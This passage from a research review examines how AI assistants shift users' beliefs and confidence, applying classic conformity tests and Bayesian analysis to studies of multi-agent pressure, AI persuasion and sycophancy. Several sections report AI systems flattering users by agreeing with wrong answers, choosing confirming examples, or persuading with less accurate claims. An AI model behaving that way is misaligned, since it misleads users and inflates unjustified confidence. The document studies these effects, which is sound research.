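People who follow a source that they know is answering at random can't be treating it as evidence. In this example, they follow it only when it is watching, which adds 15 points and suggests normative influence. Believing that the source is usually right adds 30 points whether or not it is watching, which suggests informational influence. Real results may not separate the two influences as clearly, because people may also care more about the approval of a source that is usually right.

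The four in ten errors that persisted in Edelson and colleagues' experiment can't be due to persuasion by the other viewers' reasons, because those viewers gave only answers. Some participants may have thought of their own reasons, felt committed to what they had said, or not believed that the answers were random. Others may have forgotten more of the film. Researchers can check this by counting new errors on questions for which participants saw no false answers.

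Another possibility is that the false answers changed what people remembered. In *Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence*, Edelson, Dudai and colleagues (2014) used brain imaging to study why people correct some errors and keep others. They proposed that the amygdala, a region important for emotion, alters memories in the hippocampus while people are being misled. If so, someone can sincerely remember a false answer that began as another person's claim.

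A lasting change does not prove that someone was persuaded. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* describes real, long-lasting changes of belief as the normal result of informational influence. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* reports that people's perception stayed altered after a short period of making visual judgements with a partner. *The neuroscience of social conformity* describes a study in which the brain's response to disagreeing with others predicted changes in preference several months later.

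### Removing the reasons, or removing the source

Researchers can test the effects of a position and of reasons more directly by presenting one without the other. Asch's groups gave a position without reasons, but they were also in the room with the participant. Deutsch and Gerard suggest a case with almost no social pressure. A person judges which of two lines in a visual illusion is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument he believes to be infallible gave a different answer. If he changes his mind, he can hardly be seeking the instrument's approval. Researchers could therefore give some people a position from an instrument, and others the same position from a person they trust as much, to help show how much the person's presence adds.

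Presenting reasons without a source takes more care. An unsigned list of arguments for the brake pads still implies that somebody thinks the problem is the brake pads. Researchers can tell Ana that a coin toss decided which part the writer had to argue for. The side the writer argues is then no evidence about the car, so if the list changes her mind, the reasons must have changed it. She should still allow for the writer having had no cause to mention the wheel bearing, but some people won't make that allowance.

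A second method keeps the position the same and varies the quality of the reasons. One group might read good evidence for worn brake pads, such as that the noise stops when the driver releases the brake pedal. Another might read something irrelevant, such as that most drivers have heard of brake pads. If the good reason raises confidence much more, people are responding to the reasons. If both raise it equally, people may be responding to the position, or may have read too quickly to notice the difference. Researchers should check separately that people can tell the good reason from the bad one when asked to compare them.

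### Questions that nobody discussed

Testing people on related questions can show whether they took in a reason or just a conclusion, because a reason can be applied to new cases. For example, if Ana has learned that a noise heard only during braking suggests worn brake pads, she can use this to diagnose her brother's car. She couldn't do so if she had only accepted that her own car needs new pads.

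The best questions are ones that people would answer differently depending on whether they understood the assistant's reason or only took away its conclusion. Suppose an assistant has explained to a woman why the grinding she hears when she brakes points to her brake pads. Researchers could then ask her about her brother's car, which hums more loudly as it speeds up, whether or not he is braking. If she understood the explanation, she should suspect something other than the pads, but if she only learned that "noises mean brake pads", she would suspect the pads again. If researchers asked only about another car that grinds when it brakes, she would give the same answer in both cases.

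When an experiment measures opinions, researchers have to choose related questions that match the reasons each person was given. For example, someone who comes to support a four-day working week because rested employees make fewer mistakes should also favour longer breaks for hospital staff more than before, but someone persuaded by an argument about commuting has no particular reason to change their view on breaks.

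Applying a belief to new questions is stronger evidence of persuasion than still holding it a week later, but Ana may have already known the rule about braking noises. A comparison group that answers the related questions without hearing the reason would show how many people already know the rule. Failing to apply the belief is weaker evidence against persuasion, because people often don't notice that something they've learned applies to a new case. Some may also have understood the reason when they first answered and forgotten it later.

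### Human and computer sources

Another way to look for normative influence is to vary how the source treats the participant while keeping its accuracy the same. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, tested whether people are influenced more by partners who let themselves be influenced in return. Participants watched a rapid series of dots and marked where the first had appeared. They then saw a partner's mark, and the two took turns revising their marks. The partner was an algorithm, but participants thought it was a person in another room.

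The researchers measured influence as a share of distance, so someone who moves her mark 3 centimetres towards a partner's mark 10 centimetres away scores 0.3. In the main comparison, 30 people each worked with one partner through two phases. In one phase the partner moved its mark halfway towards the participant's on average, and in the other it hardly moved its mark. The partner's first marks were equally accurate in both phases.

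Participants moved further towards the partner when it was yielding to them, by about 0.06 against an average influence of 0.34. This is hard to explain by saying that they took the partner's position as evidence, because they rated the partner as about equally accurate whether it yielded to them or ignored them. They also rated their own performance lower when the partner ignored them, which should have made them rely on it more. Mahmoodi and colleagues conclude that people were following a social norm of returning influence.

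Another 30 people did the same task believing that their partner was a computer. Their average influence score was 0.42, higher than that of the people who believed their partner was a person. But they did not return the computer's influence, and if anything moved slightly further towards it when it ignored them, so the norm of returning influence did not seem to apply to it.

*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* similarly reports that people did not rely more on a computer or a robot when it yielded to their judgements. Results for other kinds of pressure are mixed. Tsuchiya and Baba cite evidence that robots exert more normative influence when they look or behave more like people.

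The 0.06 measures only one form of normative influence. The remaining 0.28 may include others, such as not wanting to appear stubborn. The lack of an effect with a computer also doesn't show that people feel no pressure from computers. Participants believed they were working with a partner that only placed dots on a screen, and a computer that chats may seem more like a person. The rules also required people to place their second mark between their own first mark and the partner's, so they could ignore a stubborn partner but not show irritation by moving further away.

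### What decision times can reveal

Someone who hears others say "blue" before she looks at a picture may also answer "blue" because the picture looks bluer to her, or because hearing them inclined her to say "blue" before she looked. Psychologists try to distinguish these two effects by fitting a drift-diffusion model to how long people take to answer.

The model applies to quick choices between two answers, such as whether a picture contains more blue or more orange dots. In the model, people collect noisy evidence until they have enough for one answer. The starting point is how close they are to one of the answers before they see any evidence. The drift rate is how fast, on average, and in which direction the evidence then moves them. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* describes the process in small time steps. At each step, the accumulated evidence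 changes by the drift rate multiplied by the length of the step, plus random noise.

Either change can produce the same share of "blue" answers, but they affect timing differently. The next table shows figures calculated from the model for an invented case in which a picture has equal amounts of each colour. The times exclude the time taken to see the picture and press a key.

| | Answers "blue" | Average time to answer "blue" | Average time to answer "orange" |
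|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 50% | 1.00 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| Drift rate moves towards blue | 70% | 0.94 seconds | 0.94 seconds |
| Starting point moves towards blue | 70% | 0.68 seconds | 1.21 seconds |

When the starting point moves toward "blue", people answer "blue" quickly because they have little distance to cover, and "orange" slowly because they have to overcome their first inclination. When the drift rate changes instead, both answers take equally long. Researchers fit the model to all of a person's choices and response times to estimate which of the two has changed.

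In two experiments published in 2014, Germar and his co-authors found that other people's opinions changed the drift rate but not the starting point. Germar, Albrecht and colleagues (2016), in *Social conformity is due to biased stimulus processing*, repeated the analysis while recording the brain's electrical activity. They again found that people took in more evidence for the others' answer. People also processed the pictures more carefully, and the recordings suggested that the bias was present even when people disagreed with the others.

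This suggests that hearing an opinion makes people look for evidence that supports it, and counts against the idea that people saw one colour and knowingly reported the other. Someone who planned to say "blue" whatever the picture showed would already be close to that answer before looking.

*Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* reports the opposite result, a change in the starting point. The setting was different, because for one group of participants, breaking a social norm cost other players money. People may begin closer to an answer when rejecting it could cost someone else money, and may look at a picture differently when they have only heard an opinion.

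Even a clear result would not separate informational from normative influence. The starting point can move because people think one answer is more likely to be right, or because they expect it to bring a better reward, which might include approval. The drift rate can move because people trust the others and look for what the others saw, or because they want the others to be right. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* treats the drift rate as a sign of how people process what they see and the starting point as a sign of how they decide, which is a different distinction from the one between informational and normative influence.

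The method also needs many quick decisions from each person, so it can't be used on a single answer that someone has spent three minutes discussing.

### Reading the results together

Each test leaves at least two explanations open, but researchers can rule out more by combining tests. In the table, a change is lasting if it remains after time has passed and people have learned that the source was unreliable. It transfers if people apply it correctly to related questions that nobody discussed.

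| Where the change appears | Lasting? | Transfers? | What it supports | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in public | No | No | Normative influence | Fairly clear |
| In private from the start | No | No | Informational influence | Fairly clear, if people believed their answers were private |
| In public, with no private test | No | No | Informational or normative influence | Ambiguous |
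| In private, but more strongly in public | No | No | Both informational and normative influence | Ambiguous about how much each contributed |
| In private | Yes | Yes | Persuasion | Fairly clear, if the source gave the reasons that people applied |
| In private | Yes | No | Persuasion that people failed to apply, an altered memory, or commitment to an earlier answer | Ambiguous |
| In private, after a position without reasons | Yes | Yes or no | An altered memory, commitment, or reasons people thought of themselves | Ambiguous, but not persuasion by the source's reasons |
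| In private | No | Yes, until the source was discredited | Persuasion by reasons that people took on trust | Ambiguous, because they also relied on the source |

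## Applying those tests to AI assistants

Asch's students faced a roomful of people, but someone using an AI assistant usually has one source and no audience. The assistant also tends to agree with the user, so researchers need an assistant that takes a different position to see conformity in people's answers. When the assistant agrees, the effect can appear only in people's confidence, so researchers have to apply the classic tests to confidence as well as to answers.

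Many of the experiments so far have used several AI agents at once, which brings them closer to Asch's classroom than to Ana's chat.

### Several agents at once

Song and colleagues tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same. Their participants (93 or 94, since the paper gives both figures) discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. A single agent presented all the arguments, while the agents in larger groups took turns presenting the same ones.

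When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents together moved opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' side on a six-point scale, while opinions shifted 0.16 points away from a single agent's side. Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Of these differences, only the one between three and five agents was statistically significant.

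Song and colleagues conclude from participants' own ratings that the groups exerted normative but not informational influence. On a seven-point scale of feeling obliged to agree, people averaged about 3.8 with five agents and 2.9 with one, whereas their ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. But one of the informational statements was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which someone who had given in to pressure could also endorse. Some of the pressure may also have come from the agent hosting the discussion, because two participants recalled that it pointed out that the other agents all agreed.

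The study did not measure confidence. Its most useful result about using a single assistant comes from a written question about whether people had felt pressure to agree. One person in the one-agent group described feeling pressure, compared with six of the 30 people who faced five agents.

Tsuchiya and Baba did measure confidence. Their 348 participants each made 50 predictions about one question, which was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, participants answered, rated their confidence from 0 to 6, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, then answered and rated their confidence again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for participants' first answers.

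The next table shows average confidence before and after advice from three AIs.

| Prediction | All three AIs agreed | One AI disagreed with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.90 to 4.41 | 3.47 to 3.26 |
| Reoffending | 3.66 to 4.06 | 3.69 to 3.46 |
| Dating | 3.86 to 4.26 | 3.58 to 3.36 |

Answering twice can't easily explain both a rise and a fall in confidence. But "agreed" here means that the AIs agreed with each other, whether or not they agreed with the participant. The second rating is confidence in the final answer, so the averages combine people whose first answer the AIs supported with people who switched. To measure the effect of the AIs agreeing with the participant, researchers would have to report the two groups separately. The unanimous cases may also have been easier, since participants in the income task were already fairly accurate on them before seeing any advice.

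Tsuchiya and Baba separate the two kinds of influence by checking which beliefs and feelings correlated with switching to the AIs' answer. Across nine combinations of task and panel size, people who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves switched more often in two, and people who felt pressured switched more often in one. That makes two correlations per combination, or 18 in total, and about one would reach significance by chance. People who feel pressured may also differ in other ways from people who don't, so even a strong correlation would not show that pressure made them switch.

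### Confidence under opposition

Confidence can rise even when every agent disagrees with the participant. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) asked 127 people in Britain and the United States to discuss two statements with three GPT-4o agents. One was a factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was about values, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence, from 0 to 100, before the discussion and after each of four rounds.

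The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three arrangements. The table shows how much confidence rose in each, averaged over the four rounds and calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model.

| | Values | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents opposed the participant | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| One agent opposed and two supported | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| One agent opposed at first, and the other two joined it later | 8.6 | 19.9 |

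On factual statements, some of the rise in confidence probably came from people who changed their minds. When all three agents opposed them, 46 per cent of participants switched sides at least once. On values, only 12 per cent did, so the small average rise suggests that some people became surer of a view that three agents had just argued against. They may have thought of better reasons for it while reading the objections, as Heath and Gonzalez's work would suggest. Or they may have given higher numbers because they were rating the same opinion for the fifth time. Lee and Lee had no group that repeated the ratings without any agents, so we can't tell from their study how much of any rise the agents caused.

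The differences between arrangements are also uncertain. The clearest one appeared in the last round, for factual statements, when people who had watched two agents change sides were more confident than people who had faced one steady opponent.

Lee and Lee distinguish normative from informational influence by the type of statement, assuming that statements about values bring out normative influence and statements about facts bring out informational influence. Their participants' reports don't fit this assumption neatly, since people were slightly more likely to say that social pressure had made them answer against their true belief when the statement was factual. An agent can also offer evidence on a question of values such as tipping, for example by describing what waiters earn.

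The agents may not always have opposed people when they were supposed to. One participant assigned to face three opposing agents said that all of them had agreed with the participant's existing view. Coding the agents' messages would show whether the participant had misread them or the agents had drifted from their assigned position.

### Bots that give no reasons

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) comes closer to Asch's design, because its bots gave only answers. In a laboratory at Heidelberg University, 72 people, mostly students, answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their views on six statements about economic policy. They answered again after seeing three bots' answers. The instructions made clear that these were bots, although each had a nickname and a computer-generated face.

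The average conformity rate was 63.4 per cent on the factual questions and 22.9 per cent on the policy statements, but the two rates were calculated differently. For facts, the researchers took the percentage of initial disagreements in which a person switched to the bots' answer, and subtracted the percentage of initial agreements in which the person switched away from it. For example, someone might first disagree with the bots on ten questions and agree on ten others. If she then switches to their answer on seven of the first ten and away from it on one of the second ten, her rate is 70 minus 10, or 60 per cent. For policy statements, the rate is the share of the distance to the bots' position that people moved.

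No group answered twice without seeing the bots. This matters less than usual for the factual questions, because people who guessed again among five options would switch away from the bots' answer more often than they switched to it.

The bots can't have persuaded anyone with reasons. But participants earned money for correct answers and had only ten seconds per question, half as long as the first time, so they had grounds to treat the bots' factual answers as evidence. The paper attributes the shift on policy mainly to normative influence, because policy questions have no correct answer. It acknowledges, however, that people may have taken three matching answers as a sign of expertise on policy questions too. The study had no condition in which participants' answers were hidden from the bots.

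It also did not measure how sure people were of each answer. The closest measure was how much people said they knew about each subject. Those who felt they knew more about history and geography, the quiz's main subjects, followed the bots less.

The label "bot" may have had little effect by the end. When the researchers later asked participants to describe the others in their group, about 90 per cent did not call them bots. Researchers who tell people only once that they are talking to an AI can't assume that they keep it in mind.

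### Whether AI agents exert pressure at all

Tsuchiya and Baba dispute Song and colleagues' conclusion that groups of AI agents exert only normative influence. They present their own results as a counterexample, because people took agreement among AIs as a sign that an answer was right.

Both papers could be correct about their own tasks. Three AIs that agree about someone's income give a participant some evidence, especially if they disagree on other cases, whereas three that agree about violent video games may only be repeating one another. This difference would explain why informational influence appeared in only one study, but it doesn't settle whether normative influence is common. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated the pressure they felt at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it did not rise significantly with the number of AIs.

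*Social Influences in the Digital Era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022, in *Acta Psychologica*) compared AI and human sources directly. The researchers asked 156 people to estimate the number of dots in a picture, and another 102 to judge how well certain concepts described an evocative image. People followed the AI more than the person when counting dots, and the person more than the AI when interpreting images. The first result is hard to attribute to a wish for approval, since a person's approval should matter more than a program's. The second could come from normative influence, but people may also reasonably believe that other people know more about what an image evokes.

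A friendly relationship might create pressure that an answer alone does not. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI agent encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For three-quarters of them, a second agent, Yuu, took part as another listener. Yuu was sceptical at first, then either was persuaded in the third of five turns or stayed unconvinced. Some participants had chatted with Yuu beforehand about habits such as exercise or sleep.

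When Yuu changed its mind, people who had chatted with it beforehand changed their attitude by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. They may have wanted to keep their views in line with a friendly companion's. The earlier chat may also have made them think about their health or trust Yuu's judgement. The study did not measure confidence. Participants first reported how they ate and later how they would like to eat, so only the differences between groups are informative.

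People who saw Yuu become persuaded did not change significantly more than people who talked to the persuading agent alone, while people who saw Yuu stay unconvinced changed 0.36 points less. Researchers who compared only the two versions of Yuu might have attributed the difference to its agreement, when it came largely from its resistance.

There is some evidence that people report feeling pressure from several agents, but very little that they feel it from one. None of these experiments varied whether the agents would see people's answers, which is the most direct way to test whether such pressure changes what people say.

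### Persuasion by reasons

There is better evidence that a single assistant can change people's opinions through what it tells them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a model tried to persuade them in conversation.

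Some participants read a fixed persuasive message instead of talking with an AI. Conversations moved opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent further than the message did. A fixed message already contains a position and reasons for it, so the extra effect must come from something else about the conversation. The AI may have supplied more facts, answered people's particular objections, or held their attention for longer.

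Information seems to explain much of why models persuade people. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Models that made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people were not simply learning more about the issue.

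A link between the number of claims an assistant makes and the change in people's opinions also doesn't prove that they weighed the reasons. Someone who sees twenty statistics may conclude that the assistant knows the subject and accept its position without examining any of them. This informational influence would produce the same link. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of facts constant and varying whether they support the conclusion.

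When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, about 40 per cent of the immediate effect remained. All the experiments measured agreement with a statement, so they don't show how sure people were of their opinions.

A later study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), used real donations as an outcome and found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. People give up money when they donate but nothing when they move a slider, so a donation is less likely to be a favour to the researcher. But it doesn't show whether someone gave because the charity's evidence convinced her or because refusing felt rude. She may also have given while quite unsure that the charity does any good. A study of confidence could also record behaviour, such as whether Ana orders new brake pads or first pays a mechanic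 to check. It would still need a confidence rating, because new pads might be so cheap that she would order them even if she had doubts.

### Testing again later, and on other questions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand used two of the classic tests on a single assistant in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked participants again after a delay, and they asked about matters that the conversation did not cover. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Their belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned also fell.

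The belief rating is close to what this report calls confidence in the starting answer. But the assistant always argued against the user, so the study didn't test whether confidence gained from an agreeing assistant would last as long.

To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers can send people a form a week or more later that shows their starting answer but not the assistant's replies, and ask how sure they are of that answer now. The form should also ask whether they have looked the matter up since. Researchers should run the study on their own website and close the chat afterwards, because people can reread their conversations with an ordinary assistant. Everyone needs to take the later test, including the no-assistant group, whose confidence may also change. If people who lost confidence are less likely to come back, the effect will look more lasting than it was.

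Costello and colleagues' result on the theories that nobody discussed is harder to interpret, because a drop in belief across unrelated conspiracy theories could mean that people learned how to judge such claims or that they no longer wanted to look gullible. Researchers could turn the earlier example of the four-day working week into a sharper test. An assistant would tell everyone that the shorter week is a good idea, but it would tell half of them that rested employees make fewer mistakes and the other half that fewer commutes mean less traffic. Everyone would later rate longer breaks for hospital staff and more working from home, two proposals that the assistant never mentioned.

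If people took in the reasons, the first group should favour longer breaks more than the second group does, and working from home less. Both groups heard the same position from the same assistant, so neither its authority nor any pressure to agree can easily explain that pattern. The researchers have to fix the two reasons in advance and check the transcripts, because the model may otherwise give both.

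### Hiding answers, and revealing the coin toss

The private-answer test needs only a small change to an ordinary chat study. At the end of the conversation, half the participants type their answer and confidence into the chat, where the assistant can see them. The others type theirs on a separate page, with a notice that the assistant will never receive them. Both groups should answer in the same format, since people may round a number they type differently from one they set with a slider. The chat must also record the confidence rating before the assistant can respond to it.

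The researchers should also randomly assign whether the assistant agrees or disagrees. The figures below are invented averages for confidence in the starting answer.

| | Assistant sees the rating | Assistant does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed | 77 | 74 |
| Assistant disagreed | 56 | 62 |

Agreement adds 21 points to confidence when the assistant sees the rating and 12 when it doesn't. The 9-point difference suggests normative influence. The other 12 points could come from the assistant's reasons or from participants treating its position as evidence, and may include some remaining pressure to be consistent. The study should ask participants whether they believed the page was private. It should also keep their names off the page, because they may otherwise try to impress the researcher.

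The last test is to tell people that the assistant's position was arbitrary. This has to be true, so the researchers must toss a coin to decide which answer the assistant will support. After people rate their confidence, they read an explanation of the coin toss and rate their confidence again. If they had relied only on the assistant's verdict, their confidence should return to about what it was before they used the assistant.

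A fall in confidence is harder to interpret when the assistant gave reasons. Once Ana knows that the assistant would have argued for the wheel bearing had the coin landed the other way, she should suspect that it left out some facts. She could then sensibly lower her rating a little even if the reasons had persuaded her. The researchers can limit this problem by giving everyone the same balanced facts and letting the coin decide only the verdict.

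People may also lower their rating because the page makes them feel they should. A comparison group can read a similar page about a coin toss that decided something irrelevant, such as the colour of the chat window, and then rate their confidence again. Subtracting that group's change removes the effect of being asked twice, but not the effect of embarrassment at having believed something decided by a coin toss. Telling another group about the toss before the conversation avoids that embarrassment, but those people may then pay less attention to everything the assistant says.

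None of the experiments described here compared private with visible ratings for a single assistant, or told users that a coin toss had chosen the assistant's position. Other researchers may have done so, but without such results, claims that a single assistant's agreement works through social pressure rest mainly on experiments with groups and on what people say about their own motives.

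## Judging whether the rise in confidence was justified

People's rise in confidence can be justified when it comes from an assistant agreeing with them. If the assistant is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, its agreement is evidence that their answer is correct. Researchers can work out how much confidence that evidence justifies, then compare it with the confidence people report.

### How much agreement is worth

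In an invented example, 1,000 people answer a question and say they are 70 per cent sure, and 700 of them are right. They then ask an assistant that agrees with 95 per cent of users who are right and 80 per cent of users who are wrong. It agrees with 665 of the 700 people who are right and 240 of the 300 who are wrong. Of the 905 people it agrees with, 665 are right, or about 73.5 per cent. Its agreement therefore justifies a rise in confidence of only about 3.5 percentage points.

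Bayes' rule does this calculation for any starting confidence. If *p* is the starting confidence, *a* is the assistant's rate of agreement with users who are right, and *b* is its rate of agreement with users who are wrong, then justified confidence after a "yes" is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

With these figures, that is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.240) = 0.735. The next table compares this assistant with a more discriminating adviser, again for people who start at 70 per cent confidence.

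| | Agrees with users who are right | Agrees with users who are wrong | Justified confidence after "yes" | Justified confidence after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable assistant | 95% | 80% | 73.5% | 37% |
| Discriminating adviser | 80% | 30% | 86% | 40% |

The adviser agrees less often, but its agreement is much stronger evidence that people are right. If they report 85 per cent confidence after the adviser agrees, their confidence is about right, but the same figure after the agreeable assistant agrees is about 11.5 percentage points too high. They should, however, take the assistant's rare disagreement seriously.

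An assistant usually gives reasons with its verdict, and a good reason could justify confidence of 85 per cent or more for a particular person. But the average confidence of everyone who heard "yes" shouldn't be 85 per cent, because only 73.5 per cent of them are right. If the reasons justify some of them in being more than 73.5 per cent confident, others should be less confident than that.

The same logic can be used to test a whole study, because a conversation can't change how many starting answers were right. If people were 70 per cent sure on average beforehand, and 70 per cent of them were right, their average confidence in the starting answer should still be 70 per cent afterwards, however much they learned. Average confidence in the starting answer can justifiably rise only if people were underconfident to begin with. Confidence in the final answer can justifiably rise even if they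 weren't, because some people will have switched to a better answer.

People with excess confidence may have reasoned well but overestimated how reliably the assistant tells right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can check this by asking them how often they think it agrees with users who are right and with users who are wrong. People who answer 80 and 30 per cent and report 85 per cent confidence have drawn a sensible conclusion from a false belief about the assistant. If they instead answer 95 and 80 per cent but still report 85 per cent confidence, they have given its agreement more weight than their own estimates justify.

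### Estimating the two rates

Researchers need questions with known answers to estimate the rates. They sort participants by whether their starting answer was right, then count how often the assistant sided with each group. They also need to count replies that take no side separately, because if an assistant avoids giving a verdict mainly when users are wrong, the lack of a verdict can suggest to users that they are wrong.

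Researchers can also estimate the rates before recruiting participants, by sending the assistant right and wrong answers. The wrong answers should be ones people really give, because an assistant may accept a plausible mistake more readily than an absurd one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), a study of students fixing faulty machine-learning programs, started with questions that five pilot participants had asked and expanded them into 80 questions containing a misconception and 80 open questions. An AI judge then picked which of two chatbots validated the user more. This comparison shows which chatbot is more agreeable but not how often either agrees, so researchers who need a rate should code each reply separately.

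Published tests suggest that the rate at which models agree with users who are wrong can be high. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Even if a model with the average rate agreed with every user who was right, its agreement would justify raising a user's confidence from 70 per cent to only about 79 per cent. For the most agreeable family, the limit would be 71 per cent.

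Estimating the assistant's agreement rates from all users together can make its agreement look more informative than it is. Suppose half of users are 90 per cent sure and half are 50 per cent sure, and both groups are right as often as they expect. Suppose also that the assistant agrees with 95 per cent of the confident users and 60 per cent of the unsure ones, whether or not they are right. Its agreement then reflects only how confident users sounded, which they already knew, so it should not change their confidence. But confident users are more often right, so the assistant agrees with 82.5 per cent of all users who are right and 66 per cent of those who are wrong. A researcher who put these two rates into Bayes' rule would wrongly conclude that agreement justifies a rise in confidence. To avoid this, researchers should estimate the rates separately for people with similar starting confidence.

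The rate at which the assistant agrees with users who are wrong is often the less precise of the two, because fewer users are wrong. If it agrees with 40 of 50 such users, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 69 to 91 per cent. If it agrees with users who are right 95 per cent of the time, justified confidence could then be from 71 to 76 per cent. This range shows that 85 per cent is too high, but not whether 75 per cent is.

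### Examples chosen to fit a guess

An assistant can also make people too confident without saying whether they are right, by offering examples that fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths analyse this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by imagining a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant's examples come from the world at large.

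Suppose 100 drivers each think there is a 60 per cent chance that their brake pads are worn and a 40 per cent chance that a wheel bearing is. In the argument, people name each possibility as often as they believe in it, so 60 name the pads and 40 name the bearing. The assistant then mentions a sign of the fault the driver named 80 per cent of the time, and a sign of the other fault 20 per cent of the time. These are also the rates at which a car with the named fault would show the two signs. (All the figures are invented.)

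Of the drivers, 56 hear a sign of worn pads and, by Bayes' rule, should be 86 per cent sure of the pads. The other 44 hear a sign of a worn bearing and should be 73 per cent sure of the bearing. The drivers' average belief in the pads is still exactly 60 per cent, so as a group they are no nearer the truth. Yet their average confidence in whichever fault they now favour has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. The calculation does not use the actual condition of the cars.

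If all the cars had worn pads and the assistant had drawn its examples from the cars instead, 80 drivers would have heard a sign of worn pads, and the average belief that the pads were worn would have risen to 74 per cent. Batista and Griffiths prove, for any number of hypotheses, that a user's beliefs settle on the one that best matches reality when the examples are drawn from the world. They also prove that if the examples are drawn from the user's own hypothesis, the average belief across users does not change, but someone who keeps asking about the same hypothesis becomes steadily surer of it.

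An experiment tested this with 557 people, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2, 4, 6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by two". In each of two further rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed participants three more numbers. In every round, participants stated their current guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

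The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot. All the sequences in the confirming, disconfirming and random versions fit the true rule. For a participant who guessed "increases by two", the confirming version might show 8, 10, 12, and the disconfirming version might show 2, 8, 14.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
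| Sequences that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to choose. Of the participants who used it, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

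People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. This comparison was exploratory, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The other differences in discovery are less certain. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly (p = .143), and the default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = .043).

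Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent. For discovery rates, they treated any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when the default rate is only 5.9 per cent. The default and disconfirming versions differed by less than that margin, but they treat this difference as real.

Participants rated their confidence in whichever rule they held at the time. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of "increases by two" might see 40, 6, 18 and switch to "even numbers", of which she is only 20 per cent sure. This counts as a fall of 60 points, although she has moved from a wrong rule to the right one. The average fall of 56.8 points therefore combines lost confidence in the first rule with reasonable caution about a new guess, so it does not show how large that loss was.

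No group worked without an assistant, so stating a rule three times could have caused some of the 5.4-point rise in confidence with the default chatbot. But the rise was unjustified whatever caused it, because about 94 per cent of these participants ended with the wrong rule. Their confidence would have had to average about 6 to match their accuracy. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

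Uneven dropout may have affected the results. In the group with random sequences, 16.1 per cent of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. If the people who left were stuck, the random group's 29.5 per cent rate of finding the rule is too high, but even if none of them had found it, the true rate would still be about 25 per cent.

The puzzle is artificial, and few people have strong feelings about number sequences. Participants also can't look for examples anywhere else, so the chatbot has unusual control over which examples they see.

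### An ideal reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a much longer conversation, without human participants. They wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot at length.

The simulated user has to decide which of two claims is true, and starts with 50 per cent confidence in each. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps.

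1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true claim.
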